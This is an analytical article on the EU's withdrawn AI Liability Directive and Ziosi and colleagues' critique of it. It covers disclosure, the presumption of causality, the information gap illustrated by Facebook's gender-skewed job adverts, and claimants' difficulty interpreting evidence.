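# Marta Ziosi on the EU AI Liability Directive: from the burden of proof to the burden of evidence

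## Fault-based liability and the directive proposed in 2022

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposed EU law on compensation for damage that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. It would have helped injured people prove their case in court against those who build or use such systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, published in the European Journal of Law and Technology while the proposal was still pending, Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) called the directive an important step but argued that it was unlikely to meet its own aims. Ziosi was then a doctoral student and research assistant at Oxford working on algorithmic bias and AI policy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile page *Marta Ziosi*. Her co-authors were Jakob Mökander, Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari, Mariarosaria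 Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who held posts at Oxford, Yale and Bologna. The group made three criticisms. The directive would bring national laws closer together but leave people uncertain how the law would treat them. It would open up the records of high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring) but do little for people who do not know that a system has harmed them. And it would replace the claimant's difficulty in proving fault with difficulty in obtaining and understanding the defendant's evidence. The group also made four recommendations for improving the text.

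### What a claimant has to prove

National law in the EU usually requires a person seeking compensation to prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault, and that the fault caused the damage. Fault means falling short of a required standard of conduct, deliberately or through carelessness. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and the party who bears it loses if the fact stays unproven. A claimant who proves the damage and the fault but not the causal link between them therefore receives no compensation.

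A witness may be able to establish that a driver ran a red light and hit a cyclist, but fault and causation are harder to prove when an AI system comes between the act and the damage. Suppose a software company trains a recruitment tool on badly chosen data, and the tool automatically rejects a qualified applicant. She has to show that the company was careless with its data and that this carelessness, rather than something in her CV or the employer's settings, led to her rejection. The Commission singled out the second point, the link between a particular input and a particular output, as one that may be excessively difficult to prove.

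The Commission attributed the difficulty of proving fault to the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems. So many people build, deploy and operate a complex system that a victim may not know whom to sue. An autonomous system does not follow step-by-step instructions, so a strange output may not be traceable to anyone's choice. Opacity, or the "black box" effect, means that even an expert with full access may be unable to explain a given result. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, added that some systems keep learning. It also concluded that the law should lighten the burden on victims. The Commission expected that victims would otherwise face high up-front costs and longer proceedings, and that some would give up.

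Ziosi and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility for such harm the "liability gap". Their examples are automated job advertisements that show women lower-paid work than men, and credit-scoring algorithms that more often label people of colour as likely to default. In both cases the blame could lie with a designer, a developer or the business that uses the system. They distinguish the liability gap from the "information gap", in which a victim does not know that an AI system produced the outcome or that the outcome was discriminatory, and they think the information gap should be closed first.

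The Commission defined the problem more narrowly than these examples suggest. The directive would not have applied where an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision, because the damage could be traced to a human act. A loan officer who weighs a credit score and refuses a loan would probably fall outside it. Refused loans are one of the paper's main examples, so the directive might have covered fewer of them than the paper implies.

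### Fault-based and strict liability

Strict liability does not depend on fault, so a defendant has to pay for the harm they caused even if they took every reasonable precaution. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 applies this rule to producers, who have to pay for damage from defective products. The Commission proposed a revision alongside the AI Liability Directive, and the EU adopted a new version in 2024.

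A claimant under the Product Liability Directive does not have to prove fault, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The law is also narrower, as it is aimed at manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, and its revision covers physical injury, damage to property and loss of data. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to claims against anyone at fault, including a bank that uses a credit-scoring model or a private individual. Both companies and people could have relied on it, and the damage could have included financial loss or a violation of fundamental rights, where national law compensates for these. An applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects has no physical injury or property damage, so she would have had to rely on fault.

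The directive would have changed only how claimants prove their case, through orders to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court takes as true until the other side disproves them. It would not have created any new ground of liability, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2023) pointed out. Each country would have kept deciding what counts as fault and which kinds of damage deserve compensation. Hacker (2022) called the approach half-hearted in *The European AI Liability Directives*, a critique of the two proposals together.

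### Disclosure of evidence

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on the safety and transparency of AI systems, was still a draft in 2022. It requires detailed documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but the draft gave injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive would have let injured people ask a court for access to these records.

A person considering a lawsuit would first have to ask the provider or user of a specific high-risk system for the relevant evidence. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the user applies it (the final AI Act calls the user a "deployer"). If the company refused, the person could go to court before claiming damages, with enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The judge could then order disclosure of whatever was necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets and other confidential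 information. The Commission thought that early access to evidence would also prevent some hopeless lawsuits, including those against the wrong defendant.

Once a claim was under way, the court could also order a company outside the lawsuit to hand over records if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. It could order that evidence be preserved, too. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that ordinary claimants could easily meet several of these conditions.

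Under Article 3(5), if a defendant in a claim for damages failed to disclose or preserve evidence as ordered, the court would have to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. In the recruitment example, if a provider withheld its records on training data despite a court order, the court would presume that the data fell short of the AI Act's standards. The provider could still rebut this with evidence of its own. The Commission proposed the presumption because other ways of enforcing court orders take time and add to the claimant's costs. A company's refusal of the claimant's first, private request would not trigger the presumption, and it would not apply against a company that was not the defendant.

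Disclosure covered only high-risk systems because the AI Act requires extensive records only for these, and the Commission did not want to impose similar paperwork on everyone else. That choice looks harder to defend since the arrival of chatbots. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* points out that the final AI Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, so claimants would have had no default right to evidence from the providers of large language models.

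### The presumption of a causal link

Article 4 addressed causation. In an AI case the causal chain has two links: the defendant's fault influences the system's output, and the output leads to the damage. The presumption covered only the link between the fault and the output. Under Article 4(1) a court would have to presume that link if all of these conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant defied a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
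- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances of the case, that the fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

The Commission gave examples of breaches that could and could not trigger the presumption. If a duty of care confines an AI system to a certain perimeter of operation, the defendant lets it run outside that perimeter, and the damage happens there, a court could find it reasonably likely that the breach influenced what the system did, and the presumption could apply. A person with a physical injury could not trigger the presumption by showing that a provider failed to file a required document with the authorities. The missing document is unlikely to have changed the system's output, and the duty to file it does not directly protect anyone from physical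 injury.

For high-risk systems, Article 4 tied fault closely to the AI Act. A claimant suing a provider would have to show a failure in at least one of five areas: data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of a system that breaks the rules. A claimant suing a user would only have to prove that the user ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data. The defendant could then rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

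The presumption would not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It would not apply to private individuals who simply switched on an AI product and used it as intended.

Ziosi and colleagues misread two of these exceptions. They write that the directive extends disclosure to opaque systems outside the high-risk category and exempts high-risk systems on which enough evidence is already available. The provisions they cite, Articles 4(5) and 4(4), concern the presumption of causality, while disclosure under Article 3 covers only high-risk systems. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues made a different mistake in *Generative AI in EU law* (2024), writing that the presumption, like disclosure, applied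 only to high-risk systems. If anything, the correct reading supports Ziosi and colleagues' argument, because a person harmed by an opaque system outside the high-risk category might benefit from the presumption but would have no right under the directive to the records that could prove the fault.

The condition about likelihood also leaves part of the original problem in place. A claimant who cannot see how the system works still has to persuade the court that the fault probably affected the output, though she can argue from the circumstances without tracing the mechanism. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) takes a fairly hopeful view of such changes and suggests that a lighter burden of proof would give more weight in court to imperfect evidence, such as explanations of opaque algorithms.

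### Why the Commission did not reverse the burden of proof

The Commission rejected a stronger option, a full reversal of the burden of proof. The defendant would then have had to disprove fault or causation from the outset, and would have lost if the matter stayed unclear. The Commission's reason was that this would expose companies to higher liability risks, which might hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI, which the directive was partly meant to promote. In a 2020 survey of European companies, 43% of those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most commonly named external obstacle for this group.

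The Commission compared three policy options. The first contained only measures to ease the burden of proof. The second added strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The Commission chose the third, a staged plan that began with the measures on proof and left strict liability and insurance to a later review.

A public consultation between October 2021 and January 2022 had drawn 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both an easier burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. They, and especially the smaller firms, were more open to easing the burden of proof, but warned against shifting it completely. The European Parliament had also asked for strict liability for certain AI technologies in October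 2020. The proposal was thus closer to what businesses wanted, although the Commission had another reason for waiting on strict liability. It believed that the AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely on the market.

Some critics thought that even this went too far. cep's *AI Liability*, a brief from the think tank Centre for European Policy, describes the presumption of causality as a reversal of the burden of proof. That description fits only the link between the defendant's fault and the output, which the defendant would have to disprove once the conditions were met. The claimant would still have to establish the fault, the damage and the connection between the output and the damage.

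Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the Commission would have had another five to report on whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. For this review, the Commission planned to use national reports about court cases and settlements, and information that authorities collected under the AI Act. Discrimination that no victim had noticed would have been unlikely to appear in the national reports.

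## The information gap: victims who do not know that an AI system harmed them

Ziosi and colleagues describe an information gap with two parts. Victims may not know that AI was involved, and they may not know that the result was discriminatory. A customer whose bank refuses her a loan may not know that an algorithm scored her. Another customer may know about the software but have no way of finding out that it gives lower scores to people of his ethnic background. Someone else may notice that a firm hires only men but not know that software sorts the applications. The directive would have required claimants to know both, since they had to suspect a specific system before asking for its records.

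The group calls the information gap "primary" because nobody can assign responsibility for a harm that nobody has noticed. It is right that victims must know about a harm before they can bring a claim, but this knowledge is not enough. A woman who learns that an algorithm kept job adverts from her must still work out whether the advertiser or the platform is to blame. Lawmakers could also address the liability gap without first closing the information gap. Many people already know that a system has harmed them, and easier proof would have helped them even if other victims remained unaware.

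### Why the directive would not have reached these victims

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To bring a claim, a person must know or reasonably suspect that they have suffered harm.
2. Some discrimination consists of a missing opportunity, which the person who misses it cannot observe.
3. The directive's disclosure orders and presumptions become available only after someone suspects a particular system.
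4. The directive therefore does nothing for people who suffer this kind of discrimination.

The paper's example is a woman who never sees the job adverts that men see. Suppose she and a male colleague with the same experience both use a social network. He sees adverts for well-paid technical jobs, and she sees adverts for worse-paid ones. No employer has turned her down, and nothing on her screen looks odd. To discover the difference, she would have to look at his screen, and probably at many other people's, because two users can see different adverts for harmless reasons. A refused loan at least gives the applicant a reason to ask questions, but here discrimination is, in the paper's words, "the absence of an opportunity, rather than a denial of it".

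Employers aimed job adverts at one sex long before they used algorithms, for instance by advertising for mechanics in men's magazines. But a woman who wanted such a job could buy the magazine, as a Global Witness campaigner pointed out in *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising*, a BBC report reprinted by SLPI. She has no similar way to see the adverts that an algorithm selects for other users' feeds.

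The text of the directive supports the second and third steps well. The first is weaker because it assumes that the victim must be the first to suspect harm. Someone else might notice the pattern and tell her, or complain without her, as happened with Facebook's job adverts.

### The Facebook job adverts

In 2022 and 2023, the non-profit Global Witness bought Facebook adverts for real vacancies in six countries. In the Netherlands it used nine gender-neutral adverts that linked to jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or older, the Curaçao Chronicle reported. Because Global Witness had not selected by sex, any skew between men and women had to come from how Facebook delivered the adverts. The organisation then checked who had seen them in Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers.

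Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of those who saw an advert for a mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw one for a preschool teacher, according to Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, 97% of those who saw the receptionist advert were women, while 79% of those who saw the chef advert were men. In France, only a quarter of those who saw the pilot advert were women.

These figures compare different occupations, so some of the skew could reflect who is interested in each job or qualified for it. Facebook gave a similar explanation after an earlier British test, when a spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reported that researchers in the United States had addressed this problem by comparing similar jobs.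 They still found gender differences between adverts for pizza delivery and grocery delivery, where qualifications hardly differ.

This kind of skew can arise without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) field-tested an advert for science and technology careers and found that fewer women than men saw it, because younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach. An algorithm that only looked for the cheapest views therefore favoured men. The advertiser had wanted a neutral audience and could easily have been as unaware of the result as the women who missed the advert. The information gap can thus extend to the businesses that use a system, which makes it harder to say that they were at fault.

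Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to the Dutch and French equality bodies in June 2023. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor the algorithm for stereotyping and to correct it. It made no finding of age discrimination, which the complainants had also raised.

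France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, saying the system indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. Meta rejected the decision, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In the Dutch case, Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, though a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Neither case was a claim for compensation, so the women who missed the adverts received none.

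### The burden of proof in equality law

The Dutch complainants' test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then failed to refute, according to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The complainants did not have to explain how the algorithm worked or prove that Meta had been careless. The institute applied Dutch equal treatment law, under which showing job adverts to users counts as a service.

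That law is based on EU directives on equal treatment, which split the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case). The defendant must then prove that there was no unlawful discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues do not discuss this rule, although discrimination is their main example.

The rule is especially useful against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces the idea to *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), a US case that influenced EU law. The Supreme Court held in that case that the employer's intent did not matter. A company can still defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means.

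For someone like the woman in the example, equality law is in some ways better than the directive would have been. A marked difference in who sees the adverts can be enough to make Meta justify itself, whereas the directive would normally have required her to establish Meta's fault first.

But someone has to have the figures first. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, which makes a prima facie case hard to assemble. Equality law also protects only certain characteristics, such as sex and ethnic origin, so an algorithm that disadvantages people for some other reason may be unfair without breaching it. The rule therefore weakens the paper's argument about proof more than its argument about victims' knowledge.

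### Whether liability law should have to find victims

One could object that every private claim depends on the victim's knowledge. A patient who never learns of a surgeon's mistake does not sue the hospital, and nobody considers this a defect in medical negligence law. The directive dealt with proof in court, so it may be unfair to criticise it for not helping victims discover harm.

This objection has some merit. Ziosi and colleagues can reply that the Commission wanted to make compensation easier for people harmed by AI systems, and that algorithms leave more people unaware of harm by removing chances to compare their treatment with other people's. The Commission concedes on its web page *AI Act* that it may be difficult to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision. On this reading, Ziosi and colleagues have found a limit on what the directive could achieve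 rather than a mistake in its drafting.

A more practical objection is that regulators, auditors and associations are better placed than individuals to detect harm to a group. In the Facebook case, one organisation used a modest set of adverts to find a pattern that no single user could have seen, and it needed no disclosure order. If outsiders can find such patterns, perhaps the law should support them instead of focusing on what each victim knows.

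The case depended on some unusual conditions, though. Facebook sells adverts to anyone and tells the buyer the sex and age of the people who saw them. An employer's recruitment software gives outsiders no such data, so they would have to test it by sending in batches of invented applications. Even on Facebook, the research could reveal only the effects of gender and age, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, one of the complainants, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, although the group suspected that ethnic background might matter too. A platform can also shut a test down. When AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, ran a similar experiment across several European countries, Facebook suspended all of the organisation's adverts in Spain, according to its article *Automated discrimination*.

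Insiders can also reveal harm that victims don't know about. In October 2026, former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of building recruitment software that screened out women, older people and people of African origin. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reported that the company denies this. If the accusation is true, rejected applicants may not have known about the discrimination until the former employees spoke up.

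### Notifying groups at risk

Ziosi and colleagues address the information gap most directly in their third recommendation (R3). They ask EU policymakers to give providers incentives to share information about high-risk systems with trusted third parties, for example through independent audits. Specific groups could then be notified that they are more likely to face bias, discrimination or errors. This would shift detection from the victim to someone with access to the system, such as an auditor, who could see much more than Global Witness did.

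The proposal is only a few lines long and does not settle who would pay for the audits or what the incentives would be. A provider that pays its own auditor has some influence over the result, while public funding would need a budget and someone to choose which systems to audit. The incentive would also have to be large, because a provider that reports a bias gives future claimants evidence against it.

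Some companies might come forward anyway. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its own algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that in 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze must prevent the discrimination. An equality body could readily serve as the trusted third party. However, the case of one dating app is weak evidence of how large platforms or banks would behave.

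It is also unclear who would receive the notice. Facebook could message its users, but a company that sells recruitment software usually has no contact with the applicants, who deal with the employer. Auditors would often need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, just to find the affected group. The "digital omnibus", a 2026 package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, made this somewhat easier by widening the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

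Even a well-delivered notice might not give an individual a claim she could prove. Suppose an advert for a mechanic reaches 909 men and 91 women, roughly the split that Global Witness found, and a million women were eligible to see it. With an even split, 500 women would have seen it, and any one woman's chance would have risen from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 2,000. She would still almost certainly have missed it, and if she had seen it, she would still have had to apply and get the job. Over hundreds of adverts, the algorithm is much more likely to have harmed her, but she still cannot identify the job she lost. The directive would not have helped with this, because its presumption did not cover the link between the output and the damage.

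R3 would probably do more in combination with equality law. An auditor's finding that women see far fewer adverts for certain jobs could establish a prima facie case. This would probably lead to an order or recommendation to change the system, which would help women as a group in future, rather than to compensation for a particular woman.

### Notices under the AI Act

The draft AI Act already contained duties to tell people about AI, but Ziosi and colleagues objected that it left unclear how and when companies should do so. The final Act has two relevant sets of duties. One, in Article 50, covers situations such as chatbot conversations, deepfakes and emotion recognition. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but does not require a bank to tell a loan applicant that an algorithm scored her.

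Article 26(11) comes closer to the paper's concern. It requires companies and authorities that use high-risk systems from the Act's list of sensitive uses to tell people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and the person's right to an explanation.

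This duty does not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment. A grace period may delay the duty further for systems already on the market.

Once it applies, the notice should close the first part of the information gap for many loan and job applicants by telling them that an AI system played a role. It is less certain to reach the woman in the paper's example. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the guidelines classify as high-risk the tools that determine which users see a vacancy, but they were still a draft in September 2026. It is also debatable whether choosing an audience for an advert amounts to a decision about each person left out.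 If the advertiser rather than the platform counts as the user of the system, the advertiser will not know who those people are.

Even if she received a notice, it would tell her only that an AI system selects the job adverts she sees. The Act does not require it to disclose that men see different ones.

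## The burden of evidence: obtaining and understanding the defendant's records

Ziosi and colleagues argue that the directive's disclosure rules and presumption of causality "shift the problem from proving fault to accessing and interpreting evidence", a task they call the burden of evidence. A loan applicant turned down by an algorithm, for example, would still have had to obtain and understand the evidence to win her case.

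Part of their argument concerns the wording of Article 3. A claimant needs a "plausible" claim before a court will order disclosure, but the proposal does not define the word. A person without expertise may not know how much evidence is enough and may give up, while a company that knows its own system can argue that the claimant's suspicion is implausible. The court may order only "necessary and proportionate" disclosure, which is hard to judge when nobody has yet proved any discrimination. Companies can also claim confidentiality. The rest of their argument concerns understanding the records. The AI Act sets out technical requirements in legal language, so a claimant may have the right documents and still be unable to tell whether the company broke the rules.

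The word "shift" overstates the change. The claimant would still have had to prove fault unless the defendant defied a court order, and claimants already had to find and understand evidence before the directive. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain but hardly any easier to understand.

### A refused loan under Articles 3 and 4

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a credit-scoring system gives her a low score. She suspects that the system marks down people of her ethnic background. The software company that built the system is the provider, and the bank is the user.

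She would first have to ask the bank or the software company for its records, and could go to court only if it refused. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, doubt that victims would know whom to ask, because so many firms contribute to one AI system. This applicant knows her bank but may not know which company supplied the score.

She would then have to persuade a judge that her claim was plausible. Her payslips and repayment history might show that the refusal was odd, but not that her ethnic background had anything to do with it. Article 3 required only a suspected system and a plausible claim, not proof that the system caused the damage. Li and Schütte therefore go too far in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* when they describe a paradox in which people need that proof to get the records that may contain it.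 Still, the bank also holds the figures that would best support her suspicion, such as refusal rates for different ethnic groups.

Courts have some experience with the word "plausibility" because the EU's directive on compensation for breaches of competition law uses almost the same wording. As cep notes, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant under the German law implementing that directive needs to show only a certain probability based on concrete evidence. National courts might have read the AI Liability Directive in the same way, but an applicant deciding whether to pay a lawyer would have had to guess whether they would. cep also criticised the missing definition, partly because it feared that companies would use disclosure requests to learn about their competitors' products.

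If the judge agreed with her, the order would cover only what her claim required. The European Commission's example was the parts of a data set that could prove a breach of the AI Act. That limit suits a claimant who already knows which breach she is looking for. To show bias against a group, she would need data on many other applicants, and the bank could call that excessive.

If the bank claimed its records were secret, the judge would weigh its interests against the claimant's, and could order disclosure while restricting who saw the documents or attended the hearings. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about "vague pretences of confidentiality" leaves out this role for the court, but it has some basis. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) cites a 2014 German ruling that protected a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

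If the bank ignored an order that she had obtained before suing, the court could not presume a breach, because Article 3(5) applied only to defendants in a claim for damages. Li and Schütte conclude that a company that ignored such an order would face no disadvantage, but the Commission assumed that national courts had other, slower ways to enforce their orders. A more practical problem, as Noto La Diega and Bezerra point out, is that she could not ask for an order to preserve evidence until she had sued.

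Once she had the records, she would have to prove fault. Against the software company, she would have to prove a breach of one of the five AI Act requirements in Article 4(2), of which data quality is the most relevant to bias. She would have to show, for example, that the company had trained the system on data with too few people like her, because a low score would not prove a breach. The bank would have met both of a user's duties under Article 4(3) if it had followed the system's instructions and entered only relevant data, even if the system was biased. She could still have relied on other duties in EU or national law. Li and Schütte add that some countries also require personal blame, so even a proven breach might not amount to fault.

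Next, she would have to show that the poor data had probably influenced her score. The court would then presume that it had, but she would still have to prove that the score had led to the refusal and caused her a loss. The bank could reply that it would have refused her anyway because of her income. The software company could try to rebut the presumption under Article 4(7), for instance by retraining the system on better data and showing that her score stayed the same. She would probably need an expert to check that test.

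### When a person makes the final decision

All this assumes that the directive applied. If a loan officer looked at the score before signing the refusal, the bank could invoke recital 15 of the preamble, which excluded AI systems that only advised a human decision-maker.

cep and Verfassungsblog both answer with the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the score plays a determining role in what the bank does. On the same reasoning, a court could have looked past a loan officer who merely followed the score. cep adds that a provider could not have escaped the directive just by obliging its customers to treat the output as information.

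The comparison is reasonable, though SCHUFA concerned a different law. The Commission's reason for the exclusion, that a human act caused the damage, is weak if the officer hardly ever departs from the score. The SCHUFA argument could have brought the applicant within the directive, but she would also have had to show how often the bank's officers overrode the system, and only the bank has those figures.

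Li and Schütte read the exclusion more narrowly. In their example, a doctor relies on a faulty diagnostic tool and makes a wrong assessment. The patient could not use the directive against the doctor for that assessment, but could use it against the provider whose fault had affected the tool's output. On this reading, the loan applicant could still have relied on the directive against the software company.

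### Errors in the paper's reading of the proposal

Ziosi and colleagues write that a court could order a defendant to disclose evidence only after the claimant had made "all proportionate attempts" to get it from that defendant. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the condition in Article 3(2) applies to providers and users who are not defendants. Noto La Diega and Bezerra also treat it as a general condition, and the article is easy to misread this way. If the applicant sued the bank, she would have had to meet the condition to get the software company's records, but not the bank's own. The paper therefore overstates how hard it would have been to get a defendant's records.

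The paper also cites Article 3(5) for the defendant's right to rebut the presumption of causality, but that right is in Article 4(7). Article 3(5) sets the penalty for withholding evidence, and it weakens the paper's thesis, because an applicant whose bank defied an order during the lawsuit would not have to interpret any records to establish the breach. The penalty would have helped claimants obtain evidence, but a bank could still have obeyed the order by handing over thousands of pages of logs that they could not understand.

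The most important correction concerns Article 4(4). In high-risk cases, it made an exception to the presumption of causality, not to disclosure, when the claimant could access enough evidence and expertise. The Commission thought this might encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. But the applicant could lose the presumption if she obtained disclosure, and she would then have to prove from the records how the poor data had affected her score. This supports the idea of a burden of evidence better than the vague wording that Ziosi and colleagues stress does.

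This exception would have been hard for a defendant to use. The defendant had to show that both evidence and expertise were within the claimant's reach, and a claimant who could not afford an expert would have had a good counterargument. cep thought showing this might be very difficult, since a defendant cannot easily know what the claimant has access to. It also found the meaning of "sufficient" evidence and "reasonable" access completely unclear.

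### Claims by consumer organisations

Ziosi and colleagues consider a claimant who acts alone and cannot understand the documents she is given. Article 2(6)(c) of the directive would also have let someone else sue on behalf of injured people. Article 6 would have added the directive to the list of EU laws that organisations can enforce through representative actions for consumers. The Commission had in mind cases too costly or cumbersome for one person to bring.

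A consumer organisation could have hired one expert for thousands of borrowers and compared their scores, which might have revealed a pattern no single borrower could see. This possibility, which the paper does not discuss, considerably weakens its point about claimants' lack of technical and legal knowledge.

An organisation would still have had to take up the case and pay for it. Representative actions protect consumers, so they might not have been open to rejected job applicants. A pattern across thousands of borrowers would not show which of them would otherwise have received a loan.

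### What an expert could prove from the records

cep agreed with the Commission that early disclosure would prevent hopeless lawsuits, and expected it to bring more well-founded ones to court. It nevertheless opposed making member states offer disclosure before a lawsuit, which it considered a disproportionate intrusion into national law. The benefit also depends on someone being able to work out from the records what went wrong.

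Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined what an expert could establish in the best case, where the defendant cooperates and provides documentation, training data and logs. In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot hits a pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The expert might find that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and rule out interference with the sensors. But she could not exclude other explanations, such as the pushchair rolling suddenly towards the robot. The defendant might also show that the robot would have behaved correctly in slightly different light.

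In another scenario, a delivery drone hits a child. If a single opaque model turned the sensor data directly into rotor commands, the expert might have no list of detected objects to check and might find correlations but no clear cause.

The presumption of causality would have helped with part of this problem, because the expert would not have had to trace exactly how a proven fault led to the output, but she would still have had to find the fault. The study also covered only systems that cause physical harm, not pure software, so its results do not transfer directly to loans. Credit scoring may be easier to examine in one respect, because an expert with access to the system could enter the same application twice, changing only one detail, and compare the scores, whereas nobody can repeat a collision exactly. But the proposal did not make clear whether a court could order a company to allow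 such tests or only to hand over records.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's independent adviser on data protection, proposed a more direct remedy. Its *Opinion 42/2023 on the Proposals for two Directives on AI liability rules* (2023) asked lawmakers to require disclosure "in an intelligible and generally understandable form". The law firm Wiggin explains in its summary that claimants may not understand information that is too technical. Ziosi and colleagues identify the same problem, but none of their four recommendations would require disclosure in that form.

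A duty to explain would have been an easy improvement. But the company would be explaining evidence against itself and could leave out what mattered most, so the claimant would also need the original records. The EDPS also wanted disclosure to cover systems outside the high-risk category, such as those that decide who can get home insurance.

### Rights to an explanation

The refused applicant has some rights to an explanation under other EU laws. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority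 or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. In a 2025 article on AI-assisted recruitment, the legal scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski argues that this may be an easier route for claimants than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions. But neither provision guarantees disclosure, and both come with conditions.

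These rights could have helped the loan applicant to make her claim plausible, or to show that the loan officer had simply followed the score. They would have helped her less in proving fault. An explanation of her own result need not reveal how the software company chose its training data or how the system treats other people, so she would still have needed the company's records.

### Incentives for interpretable models

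In their second recommendation (R2), Ziosi and colleagues ask EU policymakers to set standards for interpretable high-risk models, whose reasoning a person can follow, and to reward providers that adopt them. The reward could be a presumption that the provider complies with the AI Act, or a simpler procedure for showing that it does. They cite research in favour of using such models instead of black boxes in high-stakes fields such as medicine.

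Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 600 points. It adds points for income and a good repayment history, and deducts 40 for living in a certain postcode. The applicant scores 580. She can easily see that she would have scored 620 and passed without the deduction, so she can show that the bank refused her the loan because of her postcode.

The scorecard would not show why the software company included postcodes or whether it had checked their effect on ethnic minorities, and she would need to know both to prove that the company was at fault. Her expert could use a readable model to work out which records to ask for, but the model would be more useful for proving causation, where the directive already offered help, than for proving a breach.

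The proposed reward could make a breach harder to prove. Under Article 4(2), a provider's fault meant a breach of the AI Act. If the law presumed that a provider with an interpretable model complied with the Act, the applicant might have to rebut that presumption before she could benefit from the presumption of causality. Ziosi and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. Lawmakers could avoid much of it by limiting the presumption of compliance to the Act's transparency rules, so that she could still challenge the training data. The simpler procedure would not create the same obstacle in court, though it might mean less scrutiny before the system reached the market.

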